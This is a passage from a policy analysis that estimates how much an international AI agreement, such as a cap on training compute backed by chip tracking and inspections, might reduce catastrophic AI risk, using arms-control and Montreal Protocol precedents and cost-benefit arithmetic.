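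$10 trillion / ($4,000 trillion × 1%) = 25%

If the starting risk is 10%, a relative reduction of 2.5% is enough for the agreement to cover its cost. But the value of $5 million per death is for rich countries. At $1 million per death and a starting risk of 1%, even an agreement that removed the whole risk would not cover its cost. The calculation gives no value to future generations, which would matter enormously if the catastrophe were extinction. For the Montreal Protocol, no plausible change to a single input changes the verdict this much once health and climate effects are both included.

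The 1% figure is made up, and a narrow agreement could cost far less. Finke expects that people could keep using AI systems as powerful as today's under a cap on training. If so, many of the benefits would still arrive, and others would only be delayed.

### Whether the precedents understate or overstate the effect

Past treaties may be too pessimistic a guide to the effect of an AI agreement. The arms treaties left both sides with thousands of warheads, so they could reduce the danger only slightly. An AI agreement might stop anyone from building the most dangerous systems, which would remove most of the danger from them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a treaty with this aim. Flyvbjerg concedes that reference classes can miss unprecedented outcomes and are hard to choose for unfamiliar technologies.

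Governments might also accept much tougher rules if they became frightened enough. Members of the NPT came to accept inspections of their industries on a far larger scale than any international body had carried out before, which Finke attributes to their strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Some researchers also propose hardware that would let each signatory shut down the others' AI computing. No past treaty gave its members a comparable power, although Finke does not assume that an AI agreement would.

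Estimates based on past treaties may be too optimistic, partly because of which treaties people choose. The Montreal Protocol and the NPT are famous partly because they seem to have worked. Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol's success partly by the availability of cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but AI has no obvious substitute. AI also has great military value, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important obstacle to restraint. Inspectors would have to check AI systems that change between visits.

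An agreement may also be temporary. If the risk is spread evenly over 25 years and an agreement halves it for the first five, the reduction over the whole period is only about 10%, unless people use those five years to make later AI safer. An agreement could even increase the risk if a cap moved development to countries outside the agreement or into secret laboratories that take fewer precautions.

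The second case seems stronger for an agreement that depends mainly on governments' goodwill. For such an agreement, a relative reduction of around 10% is a reasonable starting estimate, with a range from somewhat below zero to 50%. A higher estimate needs evidence that the past treaties cannot provide, such as proof that inspectors can track nearly all advanced chips and that limiting chips holds back dangerous abilities. Baker's work suggests that inspectors could achieve this tracking given years of preparation, but rapid progress in algorithms makes it much more doubtful that limiting chips would hold back those abilities.
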